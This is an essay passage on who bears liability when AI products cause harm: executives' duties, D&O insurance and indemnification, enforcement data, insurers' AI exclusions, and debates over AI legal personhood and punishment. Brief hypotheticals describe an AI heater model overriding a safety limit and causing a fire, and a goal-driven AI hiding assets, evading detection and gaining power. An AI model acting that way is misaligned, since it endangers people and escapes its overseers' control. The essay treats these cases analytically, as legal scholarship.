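Existing cases suggest that a company that sells AI products has the same reason to monitor their safety as Blue Bell had to monitor the safety of its ice cream. AI is probably not a central risk for a supermarket that uses it to plan deliveries, and a poor forecast that wastes money is an ordinary business loss. An AI hiring tool that rejects older applicants is more dangerous for directors, because the company may be breaking the law.

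Lawsuits can also serve as warnings to directors. After an American jury found Meta and YouTube liable for designing addictive platforms that harmed a user, the Harvard law professor John Coates asked what the two companies' boards would do with that finding. Petrin, who quotes him, argues that directors would be hard to defend if they ignored a kind of harm that courts had already recognised. A verdict against one company is weaker evidence of what a competitor's directors knew about their own product, though it gives them a good reason to ask about it.

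Suppose an AI model now controls the temperature in every heater the company sells. In March the engineers tell the chief executive that the heaters sometimes overheat in very cold houses. The chief executive leaves this out of the papers for the April board meeting, keeps advertising the heaters as safe, and does nothing else. Houses burn down the following winter.

The homeowners would sue the company. The FTC could sue the chief executive, who controlled the advertising and knew it was false, and investors could too if the chief executive had made the same claims to them. In a derivative suit, shareholders could argue that the chief executive had consciously ignored a warning and kept it from the board. Even if they could prove only gross negligence, section 102(b)(7) would not protect the chief executive. The directors would probably escape liability, as Boeing's did in 2026, if they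 had a safety committee that met regularly and asked about the heaters. If they had no arrangement for hearing about safety, they would be in the same position as Blue Bell's directors.

Suppose nobody knew the model could overheat. Bongiorno and colleagues point out that AI systems are often black boxes, so people inside the company cannot easily tell why a model behaves as it does. That makes it harder for a chief executive to spot a problem, and harder for shareholders to prove that he or she ignored one. The company may still owe the homeowners money under strict liability, but an oversight claim against the chief executive would probably fail for lack of bad faith. This gives executives a reason to avoid reading worrying test reports, since reading one creates evidence against them. The duty to set up a reporting system is meant to prevent deliberate ignorance, but a modest system satisfies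 it. No judge has yet decided how much testing of an AI model a good-faith effort requires.

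## How much of the cost does a chief executive bear in practice?

Investors who sue an American company for misleading them nearly always sue its chief executive too, but the chief executive hardly ever pays them anything. Klausner, Hegland and Goforth (2013), in *How Protective Is D&O Insurance in Securities Class Actions?*, studied 652 class actions that investors filed between 2006 and 2010. The chief executive was a defendant in 93 percent of them. By the end of 2012, 253 of the cases had settled, and officers of any rank had paid some of their own money in about 2 percent of those settlements. The company and its insurers pay almost everything else, including legal fees.

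### Legal fees and indemnification

When someone sues or prosecutes a chief executive over company business, the company can usually pay the defence lawyers from the start, a practice called advancement. Under section 145 of the Delaware Code, *Indemnification of officers, directors, employees and agents; insurance* (2023), a serving officer only has to promise to repay the money if he or she turns out not to be entitled to it. If the officer wins the case, even on a technicality, the company must cover the cost of the defence.

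Indemnification is a company's payment of its officers' legal costs, settlements or judgments. If the claim comes from an outsider, such as an investor or the owner of a burned house, a Delaware company can pay all of these and any fines. The officer must have acted in good faith and reasonably believed that the conduct was in the company's interests, or at least not against them. In a criminal case, the officer must also have had no reasonable cause to think the conduct was unlawful. A conviction does not by itself rule out indemnification, so a company could arguably reimburse someone like Joseph Dotterweich, whom a jury convicted over shipments he knew nothing about.

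The rules are stricter for shareholders' derivative suits. Any damages belong to the company, so indemnification would return the money to the person who owed it. The company can therefore pay the officer's expenses but not a judgment, as Open Casebook's *DGCL Sec. 145* explains. If a court has found the officer liable to the company, the company needs a court's approval to pay even the expenses.

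British companies have less freedom to cover a director's costs. The Companies Act 2006 bars them from paying a director's criminal fines or regulatory penalties, and a convicted director must repay any money the company lent for their defence. Companies can still buy insurance for their directors.

### What the insurance covers

Directors' and officers' (D and O) liability insurance covers most of the remaining cost. A typical policy for a listed company pays the directors and officers when the company can't indemnify them, repays the company when it has, and covers the company's own liability to investors. Delaware lets a company insure its directors and officers even against liabilities that it could not lawfully indemnify, which is why insurers could pay when Boeing's directors settled.

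Policies exclude deliberate fraud, deliberate crime and illegal personal profit, but usually only after a court has established the wrongdoing in a final ruling that nobody can appeal. Section 145 uses the same condition for captive insurers, which businesses set up to insure themselves. A settlement contains no such ruling, so an executive accused of fraud has a good reason to settle. The claimants do too, because proving the fraud could cost them the insurance money they hope to collect. The result resembles Davies's accountability sink, since a large sum changes hands and nobody has to establish who did what.

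### How often executives pay

Insurers paid the whole settlement in 58 percent of the cases that Klausner and colleagues could trace, part of it in 28 percent and nothing in 15 percent. When officers contributed, they paid between $25,000 and $30 million, with a median of $600,000. Officers paid more often in cases filed between 2000 and 2005, but in only 5.45 percent of settlements.

The researchers also compared 65 class actions with cases that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had brought against the same people for the same conduct. In 60 of them, the SEC had imposed a serious sanction, either a financial penalty or a ban from running public companies. An officer paid towards the investors' settlement in only five of those. The evidence in these cases was strong enough for the regulator to impose sanctions, so weak evidence can't be the main reason that individuals so rarely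 pay.

These figures are more than a decade old, although the rules on indemnification and insurance behind them have changed little.

An earlier study, *Outside Director Liability* (Black, Cheffins and Klausner, 2006), looked at outside directors, who sit on the board but do not manage the company. Court records rarely show who paid a settlement, so the study relied on interviews with senior partners at 91 law firms, as well as insurers and brokers. It found 13 cases between 1980 and 2005 in which outside directors had paid damages or legal fees themselves. Klausner and colleagues later counted 13 such payments among class actions filed between 2000 and 2005 alone, so the first search either missed some or ended before those cases settled. The later count is still only 2 percent of 660 settlements.

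One of the 13 cases in the earlier study was *Smith v. Van Gorkom*, the Delaware case about the hurried sale of Trans Union. It settled for $23.5 million, far more than the company's $10 million of insurance. The buyer covered the difference and, by the public account, asked only that each director give $135,000 to charity. Jerome Van Gorkom, the chief executive, made the donation for several directors who would have struggled to afford it, which is a rare example of a chief executive absorbing his colleagues' liability.

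In every other case that Black and colleagues found of directors paying for poor oversight, the company was insolvent. An insolvent company cannot indemnify anyone, and its insurance may not be enough. Twelve outside directors of WorldCom paid $24.75 million of their own money in 2005, and ten at Enron paid $13 million, although no evidence showed that any of them had knowingly taken part in the frauds. The risk can be greater for a chief executive. When investors sued Independent Energy, a bankrupt British company, four individuals contributed $2 million to the settlement, most of it from the former chief executive. Klausner and Hegland estimate, in a guest post on The D&O Diary, a blog about directors' liability, that one in seven class actions since 2000 involves a bankrupt company.

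Some companies now try to stop shareholders' claims from getting that far. SpaceX listed its shares in June 2026 with rules that send many shareholder disputes to arbitration and bar shareholders from suing as a class. To bring a derivative suit, a shareholder must own at least 3 percent of the company, a stake worth tens of billions of dollars, according to The D&O Diary's *What to Watch in the World of D&O* (2026). SpaceX could face serious court challenges if it tried to apply the restrictions to claims under federal securities law.

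### Taking back past pay

A company or regulator can sometimes make an executive return pay. Under section 304 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, if misconduct forces a company to correct its accounts, the SEC can recover a year's bonuses and profits from selling shares from the chief executive and chief financial officer, even if they took no part in the misconduct. Since December 2023, companies listed on American exchanges have also needed a policy for recovering excess incentive pay from the three years before a correction. The policy must apply regardless of fault, and the company may not indemnify the executive or pay for insurance against the loss.

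This repayment is one of the few costs that American law imposes on a blameless chief executive and forbids the company to cover. But the executive returns only the pay that the correct figures would not have justified. The rule also doesn't apply when a product is dangerous but the accounts were accurate. Some companies adopt a broader policy, but the listing rules don't require it.

The largest recoveries have come from executives who profited directly from the wrongdoing. UnitedHealth, an American health insurer, had backdated share options, choosing a past date when the share price was low so that the options were worth more. The company settled a class action for $895 million. PropertyCasualty360's *Size of D&O Settlements Exploding* (2014) reports that senior officers separately gave up about $930 million. Unusually, the officers gave up more than the company paid investors, but much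 of it was money they should never have had.

### A $100 million settlement

Suppose the heater company's chief executive told investors that its AI-controlled heaters were safe. When news of the fires comes out, the shares fall and investors sue the company and the chief executive. The case settles for $100 million, and both defendants deny wrongdoing.

Assume the defence costs $15 million and the company pays the first $5 million of any claim. Its D and O policies then pay up to $80 million, including legal fees. The company is solvent and pays whatever the insurers do not.

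| | Total | Insurers | Company | Chief executive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence costs | $15 million | $10 million | $5 million | $0 |
| Settlement | $100 million | $70 million | $30 million | $0 |
| Both | $115 million | $80 million | $35 million | $0 |

The company's $35 million comes out of its shareholders' investment. Investors who bought shares before the news and still hold them are therefore partly compensating themselves. If their lawyers take a quarter of the settlement, the investors as a group receive $75 million.

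The chief executive still loses money in other ways. If a company worth $5 billion lost a fifth of its value, including the legal costs the market expected, a chief executive with 0.5 percent of the shares would lose $5 million, and might forfeit another $10 million in share awards if dismissed. The other shareholders would lose $995 million between them, about 66 times the chief executive's combined $15 million. But $15 million may be a large part of one person's fortune, while a pension fund with a thousandth of its assets in the company would lose only 0.02 percent of them.

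If the company went bankrupt before paying, it would leave at least $30 million unpaid, and the investors might demand part of it from the chief executive. If the chief executive refused to settle and a court found fraud, the insurers could stop paying on his or her behalf once the appeals were over.

Shareholders lose far more than the legal penalties. In *The cost to firms of cooking the books*, Karpoff, Lee and Martin examined all 585 companies that the SEC pursued for false financial reporting between 1978 and 2002. Legal penalties averaged $23.5 million per company. The harm to their reputations, measured by expected lost sales and higher costs, was more than 7.5 times the legal penalties. Regulators fined only 47 of the companies, according to the University of Washington.

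### Prison, bans and lost careers

Chief executives must personally serve any prison sentence or ban from running companies, and they must pay some fines themselves. The SEC's settlements normally forbid a defendant to accept reimbursement for a civil penalty, and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) does not let firms pay the fines it imposes on their staff. Australian law also prevents Star from paying Matthias Bekier's penalty.

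A damaged reputation can also end a career. Before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, 37 percent of chief financial officers found a comparable job after their companies corrected their accounts, according to research reported in CFO, a magazine for finance executives. After the Act, only 17 percent did.

*The consequences to managers for financial misrepresentation* (2008) provides the best-known evidence that executives suffer for misconduct. Karpoff, Lee and Martin followed all 2,206 people whom the SEC and the Justice Department had identified as responsible for false financial reporting in 788 enforcement actions between January 1978 and September 2006. By the end of the enforcement period, 93 percent had lost their jobs, and their companies had explicitly fired most of them. Criminal charges and penalties followed for 28 percent, and prison sentences averaged 4.3 years.

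These consequences are severe, but they were measured only among people the government had singled out. If 1,000 companies published false accounts and regulators caught 100 of them, they might name 200 people, of whom 186 then lost their jobs. That rate of 93 percent would not include managers at the other 900 companies. Being fired may also make a manager more likely to be named, because a regulator may find it easier to build a case against someone the company no longer defends. The sample is not limited to chief executives, and it covers false accounts rather than unsafe products.

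### How often prosecutors charge individuals

The law professor Brandon Garrett's *The Corporate Criminal as Scapegoat* (2015) covers agreements from 2001 to 2014 in which American federal prosecutors deferred or gave up charges against a company. Garrett wrote on the CLS Blue Sky Blog that in 201 of 303 agreements, or 66 percent, no officer or employee was prosecuted for a related crime. Most of the people charged were middle managers rather than top executives, and only 42 percent of those charged received any prison time. Corporate Crime Reporter's *Corporate Criminal as Scapegoat* also gives the 42 percent figure.

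Garrett calls the company a kind of scapegoat that is punished while guilty individuals go free. If he is right, the company is often the liability sink for its managers, the reverse of the usual claim about chief executives. However, his figures don't prove that those managers were guilty, since companies sometimes settle doubtful cases, as Tesco did. His sample, like that of Karpoff and colleagues, also omits misconduct that prosecutors never pursued.

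The latest American totals can't show whether chief executives face more risk than before. They seem to show a tougher approach to individuals, but they don't separate the head of a large company from the owner of a small clinic. In 2025 the Justice Department's Fraud Section charged 265 people, secured 235 convictions and took 15 enforcement actions against companies, according to Alston & Bird (2026). Three of the 15 were indictments, which the U.S. Department of Justice says were the section's first against companies in more than 15 years. Of the people charged, 194 were accused of health-care fraud, according to the law firm Wiley's *2025 DOJ Criminal Division Fraud Section Year in Review*.

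Britain's Senior Managers Regime, which began with banks in March 2016, is meant to hold senior people in finance accountable. Each senior manager has a written statement of their responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in one of those areas, regulators can penalise the manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. This largely avoids the problem of many hands, because the firm has to say in advance who is responsible.

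Yet Sheen's *SM&CR sparks just one enforcement action in nearly five years* reports that the FCA opened only 34 investigations under the regime in its first four and a half years, and that only one ended in successful enforcement. In that case, regulators fined Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 in 2018 for trying to find out who wrote an anonymous letter to the bank. This was his own conduct, so even this case does not show a chief executive being penalised for what subordinates did. Critics quoted in MoneyAge's *Only 34 FCA investigations made in four and a half years* doubted that the low number showed the regime was deterring misconduct, because so many cases closed without action.

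Newer figures cover everyone the FCA regulates and do not count senior managers separately. In the year to March 2026, the FCA fined 18 individuals and seven firms, compared with 13 individuals and 16 firms the year before. It also banned 21 people and secured 17 criminal convictions (Linklaters, *FCA releases latest stats on enforcement*). A bill now before Parliament would remove the more prescriptive parts of the regime from the statute. It had reached committee stage in the House of Lords by July 2026, when Simmons & Simmons expected it to become law by the end of the year (*SMCR+ View*, 2026).

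### Insurers begin to exclude AI

Executives depend on insurers' willingness to cover them, and some insurers have become wary of AI. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes three versions, which together exclude bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes libel. A lawyer interviewed for the article has seen more and more insurers ask state regulators for permission to use the exclusions.

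The ISO exclusions apply to general liability policies, which pay when a company's product or activities injure someone, and not to D and O policies. They could still affect whether insurance pays the owner of a burned house. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) explains that the wording covers any machine-learning model that can create "content or responses". An insurer might argue that a model produces a response when it sets a heater's temperature, and the company would answer that such a model is nothing like a chatbot. If the insurer won, the company would have to compensate the homeowners from its own funds. This would affect the chief executive only indirectly, because a company that pays for many fires without insurance is more likely to go bankrupt and leave its officers without indemnification.

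Berkley, an American insurer, has written an exclusion that does apply to directors and officers (D&O) policies. Berkley calls it "absolute", according to Jones Day's *Maximizing Insurance for AI Risks Amid Emerging Exclusions* (2026). According to Policyholder Pulse, a blog by lawyers who represent insurance customers, the exclusion bars coverage for claims arising from the use or development of AI and from any statement about AI. It would therefore bar coverage for an investor's claim that a chief executive had exaggerated what the company's AI could do.

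Few executives are likely to face such an exclusion soon. According to The D&O Diary's September 2026 review, D&O insurers are still competing hard for customers, so it is difficult for any of them to insist on one. That could change if prices rose and cover became scarce. Insurers are already trying to estimate the cost of AI lawsuits that may take years to emerge (Snape (2026), in *Could AI lawsuits expose D&O's pricing problem?*). John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned in October that broad exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini (2026), in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

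Insurers worry that directors and officers (D and O) policies may already cover AI risks that nobody priced. Shareholders of Adobe, Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia have brought derivative suits alleging that managers knowingly used copyrighted material to build AI products. A D and O policy would not normally cover the copyright claim, but it presumably covers the claim that managers breached their duties by exposing the company to it.

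An AI exclusion in an insurance policy would hurt executives most in derivative suits. If investors sued directly, a solvent company could still indemnify its chief executive without insurance. In a derivative suit, Delaware law lets the company pay the legal expenses but not the damages, so if the insurer refused to cover them, the chief executive would have to pay personally.

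## Can an AI system itself be held liable?

No court is known to have ordered an AI system to pay damages or convicted one of a crime. A defendant has to be a legal person, and an AI system is not one under American, British or EU law. For the same reason, it owns nothing a court could take. Someone whose house burns down because of an AI-controlled heater has to sue the companies or people behind the software, just as if a mechanical part had failed.

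Under present law, then, an AI system cannot bear the consequences of its decisions, so premise 4 of the argument for a human chief executive is correct. But companies are legal persons only because lawmakers made them so, and lawmakers could do the same for AI. Some legal scholars favor this, and a few American states have passed laws to prevent it.

Legal personhood has little to do with being human. Liebman (2026), in *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, describes two theories of it. Under the dominant theory, a legal person is anything to which the law gives rights or duties, so companies, cities and ships can qualify. Under the other, personhood is a bundle of separate features, such as having fundamental rights or being liable for harm, so a legislature could make an AI system liable for damage without giving it a vote. Liebman found no jurisdiction that has recognised an AI system as a person,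 with the doubtful exception of Saudi Arabia. In 2017 it announced at an investment conference that it had made a robot called Sophia a citizen, but it never published a document confirming this.

### Why an "AI agent" is not a legal agent

In law, an agent is a person who agrees to act on someone else's behalf and under their control. Employees are one kind of agent, which is why a company is vicariously liable for what they do at work. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of American law that the American Law Institute published in 2006 and judges often follow, limits agents to humans and legal entities. A comment on section 1.04 classes computer programs as instrumentalities, or tools, of the people who use them. A malfunctioning program has the same legal consequences for its user as any other faulty tool, even if neither the user nor the designer expected the malfunction.

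Treating an AI system as a tool can be harder on a company than treating it as an agent. Suppose a purchasing manager orders 10,000 valves when the limit was 1,000. The company can sometimes escape the contract by showing that the manager had no authority, real or apparent, to order that many. If an AI system places the order, the company itself has ordered 10,000 valves using a tool, and its best hope is to show that the supplier must have realised there was a mistake.

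The comment describes the position "at present", which leaves room for change. Petrin thinks advanced systems may be hard to treat as tools because their actions are difficult to foresee, but he sees no sign that courts or legislatures want to reclassify them. In the AI cases he reviews, judges looked at how the company had designed the system, controlled it and managed its risks, rather than whether the system itself had acted wrongly.

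### State laws against AI personhood

Legislators in 12 American states have introduced bills against AI personhood since 2022, and four of the bills have become law, according to AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026). The table covers those four states and some of the others.

| State | Status | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho | Law since 2022 | Forbids granting personhood to AI |
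| North Dakota | Law since 2023 | Excludes AI from the general definition of "person" |
| Utah | Law since 2024 | Forbids government bodies to grant or recognise AI personhood |
| Tennessee | Law since April 2026 | Excludes AI, software and machines from the definition of "person" |
| Oklahoma | Passed by the House in March 2026, not enacted | Would deny AI personhood |
| Missouri and Ohio | Introduced, not enacted | Would deny AI personhood and bar AI from company office |
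| Kentucky | Announced in September 2026 | Would deny AI personhood and stop people using AI as a shield from criminal liability |

Two of the four laws that AI Frontiers describes as bans on AI personhood are only definitions. North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *House Bill No. 1361* changes an existing definition. Liebman points out that the original bill would have prohibited personhood outright, but the legislature removed that wording before passing it. Tennessee's law is also a definition, as the summary in FastDemocracy's *HB 849* (2025) shows. A later legislature in either state could create a special status for AI without contradicting the existing law.

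Idaho and Utah go further. Utah Code's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024) lists AI with land, weather, plants and astronomical objects among the things that cannot be legal persons, because the sponsors were mainly worried about campaigns to give rights to animals and rivers. The statute also defines legal personhood as the rights *and obligations* of a person, so a Utah court can neither give an AI system rights nor hold it liable. The Nonhuman Rights Project, an animal-rights group, has challenged the Utah law as a breach of the separation of powers, and the case was still pending in June 2026, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026).

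Some newer bills explicitly address blame. The Regulatory Review reports that the sponsor of an Oklahoma bill wanted to prevent companies from shifting "accidents onto the AI". The bill did not become law, but he told HPPR that he would look for ways to revive some of his ideas (*Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order*, 2026). A Kentucky proposal has a similar purpose, according to *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (James, 2026). A Missouri bill would declare AI systems incapable of bearing fault or liability and stop them from owning property (Didonna, *Bills would prohibit AI from being spouses, therapists and managers*, 2026).

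Banning AI personhood doesn't change who pays for a heater fire today, because AI systems already had no rights or duties. According to AI Frontiers, the main effect is to stop judges from recognising AI personhood on their own initiative. A law can stop companies from blaming their software without taking a position on personhood. California's AB 316 does this by barring the defence that the AI acted autonomously.

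### Could an AI system be chief executive?

In 2022 NetDragon Websoft, a Chinese games company, announced that a program called Tang Yu was the rotating chief executive of one of its subsidiaries. The Tennessee House Republican Caucus' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026) lists robot chief executives among the sponsors' reasons for the Tennessee law. Whether such an appointment is lawful depends on the state and on whether the post is director or officer.

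Rhee (2024), in *Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?*, writes that the law requires corporate managers to be natural persons, meaning human beings. Delaware's rule, however, covers only directors. It is in section 141(b) of the state's *General Corporation Law*, and section 142, on officers, has no such wording. Nevada requires all officers to be natural persons. California's statute does not expressly require this, and the National Law Review suggests that an AI president may be possible there. Bills in the Ohio Legislature and the Missouri Senate would bar AI systems from serving as officers, directors or managers.

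Section 142 does not say that an officer must be human, but it allows the "same person" to hold several offices, which suggests that the drafters assumed an officer is a person of some kind. A Delaware judge could easily conclude that an AI system cannot hold an office. But a company could avoid the question by leaving the post of chief executive empty. Section 142 requires only enough officers to sign certain documents and stock certificates, one of whom must keep the minutes, so the company could appoint a human secretary and treasurer and let an AI system do the chief executive's work.

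The law would then treat the system as equipment. It would owe the company no duty of care or loyalty, so shareholders could not bring a derivative suit against it as they could against a careless human officer. The board would remain responsible, because section 141(a) puts the company's business under the board's direction. Directors who stopped supervising the system altogether would abandon their own duty.

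Directors would also lose some protection if software replaced the chief executive. When a human chief executive hides a problem, directors can say, as Star Entertainment's non-executive directors did, that they trusted the person whose job was to tell them. In Delaware, they may not be able to say the same of an AI if Petrin is right that the defence of good-faith reliance does not cover AI. More of the blame may therefore fall on the directors, which counts against premise 5, that no other human could bear the consequences.

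A listed company would still need a human to certify its financial reports. Section 906 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act places that duty on the chief executive and chief financial officer "or equivalent", so abolishing the title does not remove the duty.

### The European Parliament's "electronic persons"

The best-known proposal to make machines liable came from the European Parliament. In February 2017 it asked the European Commission to consider, among other options, eventually creating a special legal status for robots. The most sophisticated autonomous robots would become "electronic persons" responsible for making good any damage they caused. The Commission never proposed such a status, and in October 2020 the Parliament concluded that AI systems did not need legal personality.

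An AI system can pay for damage only if somebody gives it money. Suppose the heater company registers its control software as an electronic person and puts $2 million in the software's account. Fires then destroy houses worth $5 million. If only the software is liable, the homeowners lose $3 million that the company would have had to pay them under present law. If the company is also liable, they recover all $5 million, as they could have done without the account. The account helps them only if the company goes bankrupt and its other creditors cannot claim the $2 million. Compulsory insurance, which the Parliament's resolution also suggested, would give them the same protection.

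Rhee, who supports legal personhood for future AI managers, would require an AI system to have enough capital before anyone benefits from limited liability. That would help, but legislators would have to guess how much harm a system might do, and companies would press for a low figure.

Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant made the main case against the idea in *Of, For, and By the People*, also published in 2017. They accept that a legislature could make an AI system a legal person, but argue that powerful people would use that status to avoid liability. The failure of the International Tin Council shows how this can happen without AI. Governments had set up the Council by treaty to support the price of tin. It ran out of money in 1985, owing hundreds of millions of pounds to banks and metal traders. In 1989 the House of Lords held that the creditors could not recover the debts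 from the governments, because the Council was a separate legal person.

Supporters of personhood argue that claimants would benefit from being able to sue the AI system directly. Petrin finds the benefit unclear, since courts can already reach assets that an AI system controls. If a trading program holds $1 million in a brokerage account, the account belongs to some person or company, and a judge can order the broker to freeze it. If the program holds cryptocurrency and nobody can find who has the keys, the assets are harder to reach, but a judgment against the program would be just as hard to enforce.

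### A company with no human members

The law professor Shawn Bayern argued from 2014 onwards that American law might already let an AI system act through a legal person, without any new statute. He relied on the limited liability company (LLC), a flexible kind of business whose owners, called members, can write most of its rules for themselves. The plan has three steps:

1. Someone sets up an LLC as its only member.
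2. That person adopts an operating agreement under which the company does whatever a particular piece of software decides.
3. The person then leaves, and the company carries on without any members.

The software still would not be a person, but it would control one. The company could own property, sign contracts, sue and face lawsuits.

The third step is legally doubtful. In Delaware, for instance, an LLC that has lost its last member normally dissolves unless somebody arranges for a new member, usually within 90 days. A founder might try to avoid this by having two such companies own each other. Matthew Scherer, a lawyer who has written about Bayern's proposal, argued in 2018 that the statutes do not permit this. No court is known to have ruled on such an arrangement.

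The state bans on AI personhood may not affect this arrangement. According to AI Frontiers, they do not address whether non-persons can run a corporation. Idaho's ban may be an exception, but this is unclear. The saving clause in Idaho Code's *Personhood Status* (2023) protects businesses and other bodies that the state recognised as legal persons before July 2022, but does not mention newer ones. The legal scholar Linda Halsey has argued that Idaho should repeal its ban because it conflicts with the legal status of companies that operate through AI.

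If a memberless company of this kind did exist, the homeowner could sue it and collect whatever it had. It would have no directors or officers to answer to claimants, or to be dismissed, disqualified or imprisoned. Limited liability would normally protect the founder, unless he or she had personally been careless in setting up the company, so a founder with bad intentions would have good reason to keep few assets in it.

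### Treating AI as an employee

Diamantis, who opposed AI personhood in 2017, proposed in *Employed Algorithms* (2023) that the law treat some algorithms as employees, but only to decide when their company is liable. A company would "employ" an algorithm if it had substantial control over it and gained substantial benefits from it. The company would then be liable for the algorithm's wrongs as it is for those of its human staff. He was worried that companies could reduce their liability by replacing people with software, because the law attributes employees' wrongs to the company but does not do the same for software.

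The two positions are consistent. Personhood could shift liability from the company to its software, whereas the employment model makes the company liable for what the software does. The algorithm itself receives no salary, pays nothing and bears no risk.

Petrin prefers this kind of solution to personhood but thinks it is rarely needed, because a human mistake usually causes the harm. He identifies two exceptions. In one, everyone took reasonable care and the system still caused harm that nobody could have foreseen. In the other, the offence requires an intention or knowledge that no human had. Philosophers call cases like these responsibility gaps.

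The employment model does not close the first gap by itself. An employer is vicariously liable only if the employee did something wrong, so a court would have to decide whether the algorithm had been careless. If the court compared it with a competent human in the same job, it could excuse mistakes that better software would have avoided. Comparing it with other software could mean finding a system careless even though it was safer than any human. The court would also have to decide which acts fell within the algorithm's job. An AI system that handles customer complaints and starts changing heater settings has arguably gone beyond its duties, and an employer can sometimes escape liability on that ground.

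### Punishing an AI system

In *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Ryan Abbott and Alexander Sarch considered whether an AI system itself could be held criminally liable when it does something that would be a crime if a human did it, and no human behind it is guilty. They answered the usual objection, that a machine cannot have a guilty mind, by pointing out that the law already convicts companies, which have no minds either, and that some offences do not require a guilty mind. They thought that punishing an AI system could express society's condemnation and might deter the people who build or use such systems, who would lose something valuable if a court destroyed one.

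They nevertheless decided against convicting AI systems, because it would require radical legal changes. They preferred modest changes to the criminal laws that apply to people, together with wider civil liability. If the aim is to make developers careful by destroying their property, a court can fine them instead, without first convicting the software.

A penalty can directly deter an AI system only if the system takes the penalty into account. AI Frontiers reports that the scholars Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein think it could be useful for advanced systems to own property and make contracts, so that the legal system can hold them accountable. The article explains that a system pursuing its own goals would need money or computing power, and might obey the law to avoid losing them even if it felt nothing. It adds that companies respond to fines without being conscious, though they do so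 through humans who fear prison or angry shareholders.

This argument is strongest when developers have failed to control their system's goals, because the threat of losing money might restrain a system that had picked up harmful ones. If developers can train a system to avoid fines, they can presumably train it to avoid the crimes, and the fine adds little. But a system with harmful goals might also try to hide its assets or evade detection, as human criminals do. Owning property lawfully could also help it gain power, a danger that the AI Frontiers article raises. The article calls the overall effect of personhood on AI behaviour unclear and does not recommend personhood for today's language models.

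The available penalties would affect an AI system differently from a person. A fine takes nothing from a system that has no money. Switching off a model need not be permanent, as a person's death is, because the company can restart it the next day from a stored file. Retraining resembles rehabilitation, but a large enough change would leave a different system from the one being punished. The company that owns the model would lose something under any of these penalties, and that is currently the only loss anyone can be confident about.

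### Which copy would be the offender?

Suppose one AI model controls 200,000 heaters. Each heater runs an identical copy of the model but has its own settings and record of the house it heats. One copy overrides a safety limit and starts a fire. By the time the case reaches court, the company has replaced the model with a newer version.

A judge could treat the copy in the burned house as the offender, but it was destroyed with the heater. The judge could instead blame the underlying model, because every other copy might have done the same in the same conditions. Shutting down the model would leave 199,999 other households without heating, and could also disable unrelated products if the company had licensed the model from a developer. If the court treats the replacement version as the same offender, it may punish a system that no longer has the fault, but if it treats that version as a new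 one, a company can end any prosecution by releasing an update.

Companies change too, but a court can still convict one whose entire staff has left since the offence, because the company keeps its registered name and assets. Rhee proposes federal registration of AI persons, which would give them a registered name. But unlike a company with its assets and contracts, a model can be copied in seconds, so anyone with its file could register another AI person with the same abilities and a clean record.

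Copying also makes political rights for AI systems dangerous, as AI Frontiers points out, since a single company could create enormous numbers of voters.

### The IBM slide and Masley's reply

The line "a computer can never be held accountable" comes from a 1979 IBM training slide, which concludes that computers must therefore make no management decisions. According to Willison (2025), in *A computer can never be held accountable*, someone found the page among their father's work papers, and a flood later destroyed it. IBM's archivists could not find a copy, though branch offices apparently often produced material that nobody archived. Willison believes the picture first appeared online in February 2017. The slide may well be genuine, but there is no sign that its rule was ever company policy.

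The first sentence may or may not be true, depending on which of the four meanings of "accountable" it uses. It is true today if the word refers to compensation or punishment, for the reasons already given, though this hardly matters for compensation because the company can pay.

If accountability means explaining a decision, the sentence is partly true. The Blog of the APA (American Philosophical Association, 2023) compares a human financial adviser with an automated system. A rejected loan applicant can ask the adviser for reasons, and can complain to a supervisor or regulator if the reasons are poor. Avoiding accountability is much easier when a computer made the decision. Human explanations can be as unreliable as those an AI system produces, but a supervisor can at least question the adviser under threat of dismissal.

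The blogger Andy Masley argues in *It's much easier to hold computers accountable* that the slide is wrong if accountability means correcting the fault. He thinks people who quote it really mean that nobody can socially punish a computer. He agrees with that, but considers punishment a clumsy way to improve behaviour. Engineers can correct software more directly by recording everything it does, examining it after a failure, and altering or deleting it, all of which would be monstrous to do to a human employee.

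Masley's main example is a driverless Waymo taxi that ran over a cat in San Francisco. He estimates that human drivers probably hit 75 to 150 times as many animals over the same distance, and many drive off before anyone can read the number plate. A Waymo, by contrast, has cameras and the company's name on its side. The company can also change the software in response, whereas a human who kills someone while driving drunk may eventually be allowed to drive again.

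Masley is right that correction is often what matters most, and that one change to the software can improve every car in a fleet. But he is too confident that correction is easy. Engineers can log everything a large neural network does without understanding why, and retraining that removes one fault can leave related faults in place or introduce new ones.

Even a perfect correction doesn't compensate the victims or punish anyone. The cat's owner gets nothing from a software update, and a family whose house has burned down still needs a new house. An update also costs a careless company little. If repairing the fault were the only consequence, the company could release a poorly tested product and fix it after the first fires. The prospect of damages or a fine gives the company a reason to test the heater before releasing it.

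Masley's example also depends on the company wanting to fix the problem. Waymo loses customers when its cars hit animals, and passers-by can see when they do. An insurer whose software wrongly rejects valid claims may profit from the error, and its customers cannot inspect the program. Somebody then has to force the insurer to correct the software. Masley himself relies on public pressure to make companies change their software, so he mostly shows that the company is accountable and that the computer is something it has to repair.

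The slide's conclusion would not follow even if its first sentence were true in every sense, because it assumes that whoever makes a decision must also answer for it. Company law routinely separates the two, as when a company pays damages for a junior employee's decision. A Delaware board may let software set prices or budgets as long as the directors keep supervising it, and they can be sued if they do not.

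## Which companies have to pay when an AI system causes harm?

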